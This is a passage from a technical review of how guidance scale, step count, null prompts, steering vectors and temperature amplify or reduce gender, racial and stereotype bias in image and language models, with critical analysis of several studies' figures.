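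The way Roos and colleagues built the null branch may have made the error worse. For these images, they averaged the model's predictions for all ten digits with equal weights. An exact null branch gives more weight to the digits that the noisy image already resembles:

- exact null score = Σ p(y | x) × score for digit y
- their null score = Σ p(y) × score for digit y

Here p(y | x) is the probability of digit y given the noisy image x, and p(y) is how common the digit is overall. Once an image is clearly a 9, the exact null score nearly equals the score for 9, so the push from guidance fades. With equal weights, the other nine digits still make up 90 percent of the average, so the push continues to the end. A trained null branch might therefore preserve more of the grey.

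Roos and colleagues concluded that the ten-digit data were unsuitable for studying guidance, so they used the two-digit version, where red and green play symmetrical roles. That is reasonable, but it means their main evidence on guidance in digits comes from colours at corners of the cube. Unintended features in photographs can also have intermediate values, such as middle age or a medium skin tone. Strong guidance might push those toward an extreme, even when the training data associate the intermediate value with the prompt.

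### Step count and added noise

The number of denoising steps can also shift a bias. When Roos and colleagues generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men rose with the number of steps from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, or from about 19 men per woman to about 76. The pictures' scores for predicted human preference levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising.

This test covered 6 to 250 steps but didn't vary guidance. The number of usable images fell from 5,990 at 6 steps to 673 at 250, because long runs take a lot of compute and Roos and colleagues kept only pictures with one clearly visible face. Even so, a fourfold change in the odds is too large to attribute to chance.

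In the digit models, the number of steps affected bias only when the sampler added fresh noise during sampling. Bias then increased with both the number of steps and the amount of noise. In one experiment, changing only the number of steps moved the share of matching colours from 46 to 74 percent. Roos and colleagues saw the same pattern in digits with two planted colours, one on each half of the background.

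They had expected noise to reduce the bias instead, because they thought random deviations would lead the sampler to rarer images. To explain the results, they propose that most paths from noise to image end in a biased picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on a biased path than to leave one.

The timing of the noise also mattered. Noise had almost no effect when added at the highest levels, above 40 on the paper's scale, or at levels below 5. The model seems to determine the background colour between those levels.

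With exact predictions and very small steps, adding fresh noise during sampling wouldn't change the distribution of unguided images, so the differences must come from coarse steps or from errors in the learned score. Roos and colleagues suggest treating the output at very many steps as the distribution the model learned. On that view, a run with few steps shows less bias than the model learned, and some of the "reduction" relative to the data is numerical error.

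### Steering vectors from skewed examples

Experimenters can plant a confound in a steering vector by skewing the examples used to derive it, though these aren't training data in the usual sense.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its replies. They sorted the example instructions into five topics and built two equal-sized sets. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic.

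The steering vector for each concept was the average activation for that concept minus the average over all concepts. Steered replies scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed examples, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

The skewed vectors pointed largely toward the planted topic. Their cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. When Xenos and colleagues used their knowledge of the topics to subtract the topic direction, the score recovered to 0.583, which shows that the vectors still contained the concept along with a large unwanted component.

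Their own repair doesn't need topic labels. It measures how widely the examples of each concept scatter in every direction around a common centre, and computes

A = scatter of the target concept − r × average scatter of the other concepts

The number r sets how heavily the other concepts count. The method finds the few directions in which A is largest and keeps only the part of the steering vector along them. Topics vary within the other concepts too, so the subtraction tends to remove topic directions. With skewed examples, this method scored 0.543, which is 88 percent of its score with the natural mix. The cosine with the topic was 0.071.

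The repair depends on the confound also appearing among the other concepts. For example, if only the target's examples vary in length, A will be large in the length direction, and the method may keep length as part of the concept.

These results show that skewed examples contaminate a vector and that the contaminated vector works less well. Xenos and colleagues didn't count how often the planted topic appears in the replies, so the results don't show whether it becomes more common. They also don't report how the skewed vectors behave as α changes. A full test would vary both the skew and α, and count the concept and the topic separately, to see whether the topic keeps becoming more common after the concept has reached its maximum, as the linear readout predicts.

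### A vector that learned the answer word

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a naturally occurring confound that is almost as well defined as a planted one. They gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, simple logic problems, each with a premise and a conclusion. The model had to answer "entailment" if the conclusion follows from the premise and "contradiction" if it can't be true. For example, if the premise is "Alice is married to Bob" and the conclusion is "Alice is married to Alice", the correct answer is "contradiction". In a test with 4,957 contradictions, the model classified none of them correctly.

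To fix this, Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from contradiction problems that the model had answered correctly with the help of worked examples, and others that it had got wrong. But every correct answer was the word "contradiction" and every wrong one was "entailment", so the vector could represent better reasoning or just a preference for one word.

When steered only on the contradiction problems, at α = 1.5, the model got all of them right. Applying the same vector to 500 entailment problems reduced its accuracy on them from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because it now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

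Other tests also indicate that the vector encodes the word. Adding a constant to the logits of the answer words gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only at the final answer word repaired every contradiction, but steering only during the written reasoning repaired none. A vector extracted by a second method had a similar effect, lowering accuracy on the entailment problems to 44.2 percent.

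Yuan and Vlachos did vary α, but their text and table disagree about the results. According to the text, strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to correct the answers to contradiction problems, strengths from 1.0 upward override the model's answers everywhere, and no strength in between avoids both problems. In the table, accuracy is 100 percent at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, then falls to 68.3 percent at 1.5. The table's 69.6 percent for the unsteered model matches that model's accuracy on entailment and contradiction problems combined, so the 100 percent appears to cover both kinds.

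If the table is right, moderate steering fixes the contradictions without harm, and the false answers appear only when α is too high. A constant push toward "contradiction" could produce this pattern if the model already favoured "entailment" less strongly on the contradiction problems. If the text is right, the side effect occurs at every useful strength. The sweep can't show how the confound grows with α until someone resolves the conflict between the table and the text.

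The paper suggests three ways to build a cleaner vector: balancing the correct and incorrect examples so that each answer word appears equally often in both, removing the part of the vector that points toward the answer words, and swapping the labels in the examples. The test on problems the model already solves could check any of these methods. It exposes this confound because those problems use the same two answer words, unlike an unrelated quiz.

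### Age directions that also change gender

The same problem affects steering in image generators. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) add a vector to the prompt's text embedding before the image model uses it. They compute the vector from pairs of short prompts that differ in the attribute they want to control.

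If the pairs for age contrast "a young woman" with "an old man", the vector changes gender along with age. Ekin and Gandelsman address this by using balanced pairs, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and averaging only the representations of the words for age. In their examples, age then changes with less change in gender. They made both corrections together, so the examples don't show how much each contributed.

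They vary the steering strength to create a smooth slider, and warn that values that are too high change other attributes. An automatic search discards strengths at which the picture differs too much from the original. But this limits only the total change, so it doesn't distinguish a large change in age from a smaller one combined with a change in gender. For the skewed age vector, their evidence is a set of example images. Labelling the gender of a few hundred faces at each strength would measure any amplification.

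Tan, Chanin and colleagues had reported related problems in language models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They varied the steering strength and measured, for each input, how quickly the model's preference for the intended behaviour changed. The effect differed greatly between inputs, and for some behaviours, spurious factors such as the letter that marked the answer explained part of the difference. For some inputs, stronger steering made the intended behaviour less likely. An average over all inputs can hide such reversals, so a test of a confounded vector should also report results separately for inputs with and without the confound.

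## Guidance sweeps in released image models

Kim and colleagues swept the guidance scale on three released models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, and counted the men and women in pictures of 33 occupations. Stronger guidance usually increased the share of the gender that holds most of the real jobs in that occupation. The many exceptions largely fit the idea that guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompted pictures from those the null branch produces.

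### The occupation sweep

Kim and colleagues prompted each model for a photo of the face of someone in the occupation. For each occupation, they generated 100 images with each of three random seeds at each of five evenly spaced guidance scales, or 49,500 images per model. They used a detector to remove images without a person, then labelled the rest as male or female with CLIP, a caption-matching network.

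The range for each occupation is the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across the five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the range averaged 15.9 percentage points across occupations. On Stable Diffusion 3, it averaged 9.9 points in a larger test with four wordings of the prompt.

Total bias is the distance between the share of women and 50 percent. At the worst guidance scale, it averaged 32.5 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43.0 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 44.3 on FLUX.2. A total bias of 44.3 points means a split of about 94 to 6.

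Changing the scale can't reduce an occupation's total bias by more than its range across scales, which limits how much of the imbalance the choice of scale can explain. On FLUX.2, the average occupation was therefore still at least 28 points from an even split at its most balanced scale (44.3 − 15.9).

The ranges of the three models aren't directly comparable, because the sweeps start at different points. FLUX.2's runs from the neutral setting, w = 1, to 5, Stable Diffusion 3's from 1.5 to 7.5, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's from 2.5 to 12.5. Most of the change in the coloured digits happened at low scales, so the Stable Diffusion 1.5 sweep probably misses much of the amplification.

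Some of the gap between the highest and lowest shares in any range is due to chance. If Kim and colleagues scored each seed's 100 images separately, as their error estimates suggest, that gap across five independent batches would be about 12 points for a true share of 50 percent and about 5 points for a true share of 95 percent. Reusing the same starting noise at every scale would reduce this chance variation between batches.

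CLIP's gender labels are fairly reliable on average. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared them with labels from seven people on 200 images, and CLIP matched the majority 98 percent of the time. But errors that vary with guidance would still distort a sweep. If CLIP is more likely to label someone in a hard hat as a man, and guidance adds hard hats, the measured share of men will rise even if the people otherwise look the same. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the same stereotype could affect both the picture and its label. The labels cover only perceived gender in two categories, which leaves out non-binary people.

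The results also depend on sampler settings, such as the number of denoising steps. Roos and colleagues found that their pictures of lawyers became more male as the number of steps rose, and they argue that researchers should therefore choose the settings of their baselines more carefully. Kim and colleagues used 30 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 28 for the other two models.

### Why men gain more often than women

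Kim and colleagues could find the majority gender for 25 of the occupations in American workforce statistics. Four wordings of each prompt gave 52 cases from male-majority occupations and 48 from female-majority ones. They compared the lowest guidance scale with the highest.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority cases in which men gained | 39 of 52 (75.0%) | 50 of 52 (96.2%) |
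| Female-majority cases in which women gained | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 19 of 48 (39.6%) |
| Average gain for men in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average gain for women in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

If two or three cases had come out differently on Stable Diffusion 3, the difference between 75.0 and 70.8 percent would disappear. The asymmetry on FLUX.2 is much too large for so few cases to erase.

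The majority labels describe the American workforce, not the model's pictures. Photographers are labeled female-majority because 50.7 percent are women, and scientists male-majority because 50.6 percent are men. A model may draw mostly men in an occupation where most workers are women. So the 39.6 percent figure doesn't mean that guidance reduced the model's own majority in the other 60 percent of cases.

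Kim and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the null branch. By the group-odds identity, guidance should not change the share of women when that share equals the share among people the model draws without a prompt. As with the coloured digits, they fitted a curve to the shares at the lowest and highest guidance scales and looked for the point where the two were equal. That point was 61 percent women on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63 percent on FLUX.2. The fits were close, with R-squared between 0.88 and 0.96 across the three models.

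A crossing at 63 percent makes a large difference in the equal-fit formula. Here is what it gives for three invented occupations when w rises from 1 to 5:

| Women at w = 1 | Women at w = 5 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 89% |
| 55% | 24% |
| 30% | 0.2% |

The share of women rises 19 points in the occupation with 70 percent women, while the share of men rises almost 30 points in the occupation with 70 percent men. In the middle row, women lose the majority they had at the neutral setting. Real samplers will often shift these shares less than the formula predicts, but a null branch that leans female should still favour men in this way.

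To test the explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the null prompt toward "male" without changing the network or the occupation prompts. The crossing moved in the predicted direction, to 52 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 50 percent on FLUX.2. The direction is the important result. Landing on exactly 50 percent isn't very informative, because the size of the shift is adjustable.

On Stable Diffusion 3, the difference in gains between the two sides of the crossing fell from 3.8 to 0.3 points. On FLUX.2 it fell only from 8.2 to 4.7 points, so the null branch probably isn't the whole explanation there. Kim and colleagues infer the female lean from the crossing, but counting the men and women in pictures made without a prompt would check it more directly.

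Researchers usually describe web data as male-biased, so it isn't clear where a female lean would come from. Kim and colleagues had no access to the two newer models' training data and can only suggest that rebalancing gender during training may have caused it. If so, a developer who added women to reduce bias could have made images of engineers more male at the guidance scales people use. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the crossing was below 50 percent women, as expected from male-biased web images, although the pattern was noisier.

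The wording of the prompt can also determine whether stronger guidance produces more men or more women, which a sweep with one prompt per occupation would miss. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 9 percent women for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65 percent for an attorney at work. If guidance switches from favoring men to favoring women somewhere between those two percentages, strengthening it will make the portraits more male and the workplace pictures more female.

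### Moving the null prompt

StayFair, Kim and colleagues' repair, shifts the null prompt by a different amount for each occupation. A text encoder converts words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the method changes the null embedding:

shifted null = E(empty prompt) + s × [E(male) − E(female)] / |E(male) − E(female)|

E is the encoder's output and s is the size of the shift. The sampler subtracts the null branch, so making that branch more male weakens the push toward men. A search varies s until the share of women is about the same at the lowest and highest guidance scales.

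On FLUX.2, this reduced the average range from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and some of what remains may be due to chance. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, barely changed, from 28.18 to 28.17. So as far as CLIP can measure, at least about half of the movement in gender was unnecessary for matching the prompt.

The pictures were still far from balanced, because the method is meant to hold the share steady, whatever it is. Total bias at the worst scale fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points on FLUX.2, which is still a split of 86 to 14. It fell from 43.0 to 36.6 on Stable Diffusion 3 and only from 32.5 to 30.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

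The search also needs many test images for every new prompt. A version that needs fewer generates five images at the lowest scale and five at the highest, counts the women, and looks up a shift that worked for similar prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, with four wordings per occupation, the average range was 9.9 points under ordinary guidance, 8.6 with the lookup and 7.8 with the full search. Five images are too few to estimate the share of women reliably, so the lookup sometimes picks a shift that is too small or in the wrong direction, which can make the bias worse.

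### Race

With two groups, one can only grow at the other's expense. Kim and colleagues repeated the Stable Diffusion 3 sweep with four racial labels, White, Black, Asian and Indian, and found more varied changes:

- For authors, the majority group gained and a minority group lost.
- For singers and scientists, the majority lost and a minority gained.
- For photographers, two groups gained at once.

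The group that lost share wasn't always the smallest either, so guidance doesn't always favour the majority, although it often does for gender. The group-odds identity allows all of these patterns, because even a minority can gain share if it is rarer among people generated without a prompt. Kim and colleagues don't report the racial mix of the null branch, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

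They measured the range for race as half the sum of the absolute changes in the four groups' shares, which is the smallest proportion of pictures that would have to change group to turn one mix into the other. The range averaged 20.2 points under ordinary guidance and 16.0 with a shifted null prompt. For each occupation, they shifted the null prompt along a line between the groups with the largest rise and the largest fall. For photographers, the line ran only between the White and Indian labels, but the rise in Asian photographers also flattened.

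Racial labels are probably less reliable than gender labels, because CLIP had to assign every picture to one of four groups and Kim and colleagues set no minimum confidence for race. Some of the measured shift in race may come from ambiguous pictures whose label changed when guidance altered the lighting or colour.

### Models debiased at one scale

Developers who want balanced pictures usually change the model itself and tune it at one guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested two such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One fine-tunes the model until its pictures approach the desired mix. The other, Unified Concept Editing, directly changes the layers that connect the prompt to the image. Both versions were debiased at w = 7.5, and the mix of pictures they produced drifted at other scales.

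An obvious remedy is to debias at several guidance scales. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of doing this and compared them with adding a shifted null prompt to the original debiased models. The table gives the average range.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Concept editing |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased at w = 7.5 only | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| One model, random scales during debiasing | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| A separate model for each scale | 17.9 | 30.6 |
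| Debiased at w = 7.5, with shifted null prompt | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Random scales helped the fine-tuned model but raised its total bias at w = 7.5, the scale most people would use, from 13.7 to 17.7 points. They didn't help concept editing at all. Kim and colleagues suggest that concept editing can move the model only along a fixed line, whereas fine-tuning can adjust many weights in different directions.

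Separate models for each guidance scale had a different problem, which is that each can be close to even at its own scale while they err in different directions. If one model draws 42 percent women and the next draws 58 percent, total bias is only 8 points at both scales, but the range is 16. With concept editing, the procedure also failed at two of the five scales, so Kim and colleagues had to use the model made for 7.5 at those scales.

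The shifted null prompt works better here because it leaves the debiased prediction unchanged at its own scale and adjusts only the difference:

prediction at w = debiased prediction at 7.5 + (w − 7.5) × [prompted prediction − shifted null prediction]

At w = 7.5 the second term is zero, so the method keeps whatever bias the debiased model still has at that scale. For the fine-tuned debiased model, that bias averaged 13.7 points.

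### Turning guidance down

The simplest way to limit amplification is to lower the guidance scale. In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this by generating 1,000 Stable Diffusion images per occupation at each of five scales, for doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers. As the scale fell, the majority gender became less common, but the images also matched their prompts less well.

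Adding random noise to the prompt's embedding had a similar drawback. It made the majority gender less common in pictures of most occupations, but it also lowered the CLIP score, and some pictures no longer fitted the prompt "a photo of a doctor". In Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of teachers, where the gender split was less extreme to begin with, noise increased the imbalance.

The shifted null prompt reduced the movement in gender while the match to the prompt stayed the same. This is evidence that the wanted and unwanted features can be separated, so that getting a recognisable doctor doesn't require accepting more men. Lowering the guidance scale weakens every difference between the prompted pictures and the null branch, whereas shifting the null prompt mainly changes the difference in gender.

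Eunji Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a method they call weak guidance. For each picture, it picks "male" or "female" at random and adds that word's direction to the embedding, only in the positions after the prompt's words. If the user asks for a male doctor, the picture usually still shows a man. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of women among pictured CEOs rose from 3 to 39 percent. Across eight occupations, the average distance from an even split fell from 40 to 17 points. The CLIP score for general captions didn't fall. The share of men among pictured nurses rose only from 0.7 to 3.9 percent.

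In the StayFair tests, weak guidance worked less well at low guidance scales, probably because it acts through the prompt and guidance multiplies the prompt's effect. Fair Diffusion, an older method that adds a separate push toward one gender, failed at high scales, where the prompt's effect outgrew that push. Shifting the null prompt away from the chosen gender reduced average bias from 6.6 to 2.9 points for weak guidance and from 5.4 to 3.8 for Fair Diffusion, but slightly lowered CLIP scores in both cases.

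### When prompts don't resemble captions

The mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues found bears on many claims about bias amplification. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its training data across 62 occupations. For each occupation they measured

amplification = |share of women generated − 50| − |share of women in training images − 50|

With 500 training images whose captions named the occupation, the average was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to exaggerate its data considerably. But the test prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5 percent of the captions did. Captions mention gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. Among pictures of mechanics, captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men.

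For a prompt that leaves gender open, the relevant training images are those whose captions also leave it open. In the paper's example, about 25 percent of all training images of engineers show women, but only about 10 percent of those with gender-neutral captions do. A model that draws 10 percent women for "engineer" may simply be copying the second group. The apparent amplification shrank as the captions and prompts became more alike:

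| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

This weakens Eunji Kim and colleagues' claim that Stable Diffusion 1.5 exaggerates its training data. They report that women make up 41 percent of doctors in the data and 8 percent in the generated pictures. But they took the training shares from Seshadri and colleagues' first comparison, which produced the 12.57-point figure. They also chose their eight occupations because the gap between the data and the pictures was large.

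The guidance sweeps are different because they compare the same model at different guidance scales. The prompt and its mismatch with the training captions are the same at w = 1 and w = 5. The mismatch may explain why a model starts with 10 percent women among its engineers, but not why that share changes when only the scale does. The objection also doesn't apply to the null-prompt test, which changed neither the training data nor the occupation prompts.

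The gender shifts in the sweeps are probably larger than they would be for detailed prompts, because the sweeps all use short prompts that leave gender open, so guidance can change it. When Seshadri and colleagues used captions that stated a gender, 98.41 percent of the pictures matched the gender in the corresponding training image, so guidance could hardly change the gender shares. Even for captions that didn't state a gender, amplification averaged only 2.05 points, perhaps because details such as clothing and setting already made one gender more likely.

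However, an average near zero can include changes in both directions, because an occupation that becomes more balanced cancels one that becomes less so. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations in which the majority changed between the data and the pictures, such as authors and painters. Guidance might have pushed a small majority across 50 percent in those cases.

They didn't vary the guidance scale, so their results can't show how much of the remaining 4.35 points comes from guidance. Repeating the matched comparison at several scales, starting from w = 1, would separate what the model learned from what guidance added.

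### Auditing without generating every picture

A sweep multiplies the computation needed for a fairness test by the number of guidance scales. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose replacing most of the image generation with a small transformer. They use CLIP to score how masculine the unfinished picture looks after each of the 50 denoising steps, then train the transformer to predict the next score from the earlier scores and the guidance scale. It can then predict the whole series of scores for a picture at a new scale without generating the picture.

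Rahman and colleagues trained their score-prediction model on guidance scales from 0 to 9. They tested it on eight other scales, up to 20, using one prompt each for a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist. In 18 of the 24 tests, the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as one would expect the scores of two random samples of real pictures to match each other. Predicting a score took 0.26 seconds, compared with 5.04 seconds for a real picture.

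The predictor saves less time than this 19-fold difference suggests, because each prompt needed its own set of 6,000 real images, 1,000 at each of the six training scales. An auditor who had those images could count the men and women at those scales directly. The predictor saves time only when someone wants many more scales or samples for the same prompt.

The audit tested whether the average masculine score stayed within 0.10 of an even 0.50 at every guidance scale. The table gives the estimated largest distance from 0.50 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

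| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | Shifted null prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

The prompts for lawyers and librarians failed with either kind of guidance, and the result for scientists was inconclusive. The shifted null prompt helped much more with lawyers, whom the model drew mostly as men, than with librarians, whom it drew mostly as women. With only one prompt per occupation, this doesn't establish a general difference between male- and female-dominated jobs.

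The intervals include the error from simulating a limited number of samples but not the predictor's own error, which reached 0.09 for scientists at w = 20. An error that large wouldn't change the verdict for lawyers or librarians under ordinary guidance. For scientists, it is almost as large as the permitted distance from 0.50, so simulating more samples might narrow the interval enough for a verdict without making that verdict reliable.

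## Temperature sweeps in language models

Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, so values below 1 should strengthen whichever answer is already most likely, and values above 1 should make rare answers more common. A low temperature should therefore exaggerate a bias only if the biased answer is already the most likely one, and suppress it if the unbiased answer is. Published sweeps show both effects, and many show almost no effect.

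### Biases that shrink as the temperature rises

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 1,000 times at each temperature for a random digit from 0 to 9. The model answered 7 every time at T = 0, about 70 percent of the time at T = 0.7 and about 40 percent of the time at T = 1.5. A fair choice would produce each digit 10 percent of the time. Asked to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, the model picked Biden almost every time at T = 0 and more than half the time at T = 1.5.

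The power formula explains most of this. If the other nine digits were equally likely, a 70 percent share at T = 0.7 would become 48 percent at T = 1 and 32 percent at T = 1.5. The measured 40 percent is somewhat higher than the predicted 32 percent, as we'd expect if a few of the other digits were also more likely than the rest. 7 remains the most likely digit at every temperature, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order.

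*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) tests the formula more directly, on a language model that starts from blanked-out text and fills in the words in no fixed order. The paper measures how steeply the gender in the finished text follows the model's own estimate of how likely each gender is. A slope of 1 means the sampler reproduces the estimate, and a higher slope means the sampler exaggerates it. In LLaDA, a model first released in 2025, raising the temperature T from 0.3 to 1.3 lowered the slope roughly in proportion to 1/T, as the formula predicts for log odds.

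That result holds only for samplers that choose which blank to fill without using the word drawn for it. Samplers that do use the drawn word tend to reject unlikely words, and their slope stayed above 1.4 at every temperature, so raising the temperature doesn't undo the exaggeration for them.

Some newer models also give more stereotyped answers at lower temperatures. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked six models, mostly from 2025, which of three options most people would consider typical: a stereotype, its opposite or something unrelated. Each model answered 18,000 prompts at each temperature. Grok 4.1 chose the stereotype in 67.0 percent of them at T = 1, the neutral setting, 69.8 percent at T = 0.7 and 77.7 percent at T = 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose only from 67.2 percent at T = 1 to 70.3 percent at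 T = 0. Basu and Chakraborty accept that the question may measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than a tendency to act on them.

### Bias in generated code

The largest effects come from older models writing code. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 343 programming tasks, such as writing a function that decides whether someone would make a suitable journalist. Each task lists relevant attributes, such as communication skills, and attributes that shouldn't matter, such as gender and religion. A program counts as biased if changing only one of the attributes that shouldn't matter changes its decision. Each model wrote five programs per task at each temperature, and the table shows the percentage of working programs that were biased.

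| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70b (2024) | 28.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 60.6 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 36.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| codechat-bison (2023) | 40.1 | 35.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 19.4 |

Rabbi and colleagues attribute CodeLlama's rise to low temperatures forcing the model toward likely, stereotyped code. But at T = 1, an average of only 28.5 percent of its programs were biased. If each task were a choice between one biased and one unbiased program, a lower temperature would raise the biased share only on tasks where biased code was already in the majority. With that average, at most 57 percent of the tasks could have such a majority, so lowering the temperature couldn't raise the average to 65.2 percent.

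The rise makes sense if the unbiased programs differ from one another more than the biased ones do. Suppose that at T = 1 one biased program has a probability of 30 percent and 70 different unbiased programs have 1 percent each. If the model chose a whole program in one step, the biased program's probability would rise to 93 percent at T = 0.5, because it is the most likely single program even though most programs are unbiased. Models generate code one token at a time, so small changes at each token can also add up. Rabbi and colleagues don't report how varied the programs were, which would test this explanation.

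Lowering the temperature halved the bias in codechat-bison. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training suppresses bias best at low temperatures. This fits the formula if the training made unbiased code the most likely output, because a low temperature removes rarer outputs, which would then include biased code. They didn't compare the model with a version that lacked the training, so their suggestion is untested.

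Even within one model, changing the temperature can increase one bias and reduce another. As GPT-3.5 Turbo's temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of its programs that discriminated by employment status rose from 33.2 to 40.1 percent, while the share that discriminated by gender fell from 20.9 to 15.2 percent. The overall score rose, so someone who looked only at that score would miss the fall in gender bias.

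Some of the figures for intermediate temperatures look wrong. A program that discriminates by age counts as biased, so the overall percentage can't be lower than the percentage for age. But for codechat-bison at T = 0.4, the paper reports 27.0 percent for age and 21.8 percent overall. Claude 3 Haiku's overall figure at T = 0.6 is also lower than its figure for employment status. The figures at T = 0.2 and T = 1.0 don't have this problem, so the contrast between CodeLlama and codechat-bison doesn't depend on the doubtful figures. The shape of Claude 3 Haiku's curve might.

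### Why many models barely change

For the other four models in *Contextual StereoSet* (ERNIE 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B), the rate of choosing the stereotype changed by less than half a percentage point between T = 0 and T = 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose the stereotype in 79.9 percent of prompts at T = 0 and 80.0 percent at T = 1.

The model probably gave one answer nearly all the probability on each prompt, and that answer was the stereotype on about four fifths of the prompts. If it had instead had an 80 percent chance of choosing the stereotype on every prompt, T = 0 would have produced the stereotype every time. Changing the temperature has little effect when one answer is so dominant, since an answer with a probability of 99.9 percent at T = 1 still has 97 percent at T = 2. Temperature could also have removed stereotypes on some prompts and added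 about as many on others, but an almost exact balance in four models would be a coincidence.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* reports a similar result for Qwen, a model that generates text from left to right. Always taking the most likely token raised the share of women in its text only from 78.6 to 81.7 percent.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how the chance that a model adopts an opinion depends on how many others hold it. If that chance came from random sampling of the answer, cutting the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 should make the curve of chance against number of holders five times as steep. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, both from 2025, the curves at different temperatures overlapped. The variation probably came from differences between prompts, which temperature doesn't affect. All the temperatures tested were well below the neutral setting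 of 1, so the sweep doesn't show how the models behave there.

Other sampling settings can also hide an effect. *FAIRGAMER* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models play game characters who set prices, share out resources or decide whether to raid a rival, and scored how consistently each model treated characters of different races, ages, nationalities and classes. DeepSeek-V3.2 became slightly fairer as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, by at most about 5 percent, with the largest changes in the competitive games.

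The same model moved in that direction in *Contextual StereoSet*. But Shi and colleagues' standard setup also used a top-p of 0.7, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 70 percent. A token with a probability of 75 percent at T = 1 is then the only one available, as at T = 0. If they kept top-p at 0.7 during the sweep, that setting would have removed much of the difference between temperatures.

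### When noise looks like bias

Pandey and Chhetri (2026) seem to have found the opposite of Basu and Chakraborty. They wrote pairs of sentences about Nepali society, one stating a stereotype and the other contradicting it, and asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to rate their agreement with each from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B. In a sample of 405 pairs, the share in which the stereotype got the higher rating rose from 0.36 at T = 0 to 0.43 at T = 1.

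The stereotype was the less common winner at T = 0, so the formula predicts some rise. The scoring rule may add to it, because a tie counts as unbiased. Higher temperatures make the ratings more random, which breaks ties, and about half of the broken ties will favour the stereotype. If 14 percent of the pairs were tied at T = 0, random tie-breaking alone would raise the share from 0.36 to 0.43. Pandey and Chhetri don't report how often the contradicting sentence won at each temperature. If its share also rose, the models would have become less consistent rather than more prejudiced.

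They also gave the models the opening words of each stereotype and classified the completions. The share of stereotyped completions stayed between 0.740 and 0.755. This measure is hard to interpret, because a completion was supposed to count as stereotyped only if its similarity to the original sentence exceeded 0.7, but the average similarity was about 0.22, so fewer than a third of the completions could have passed.

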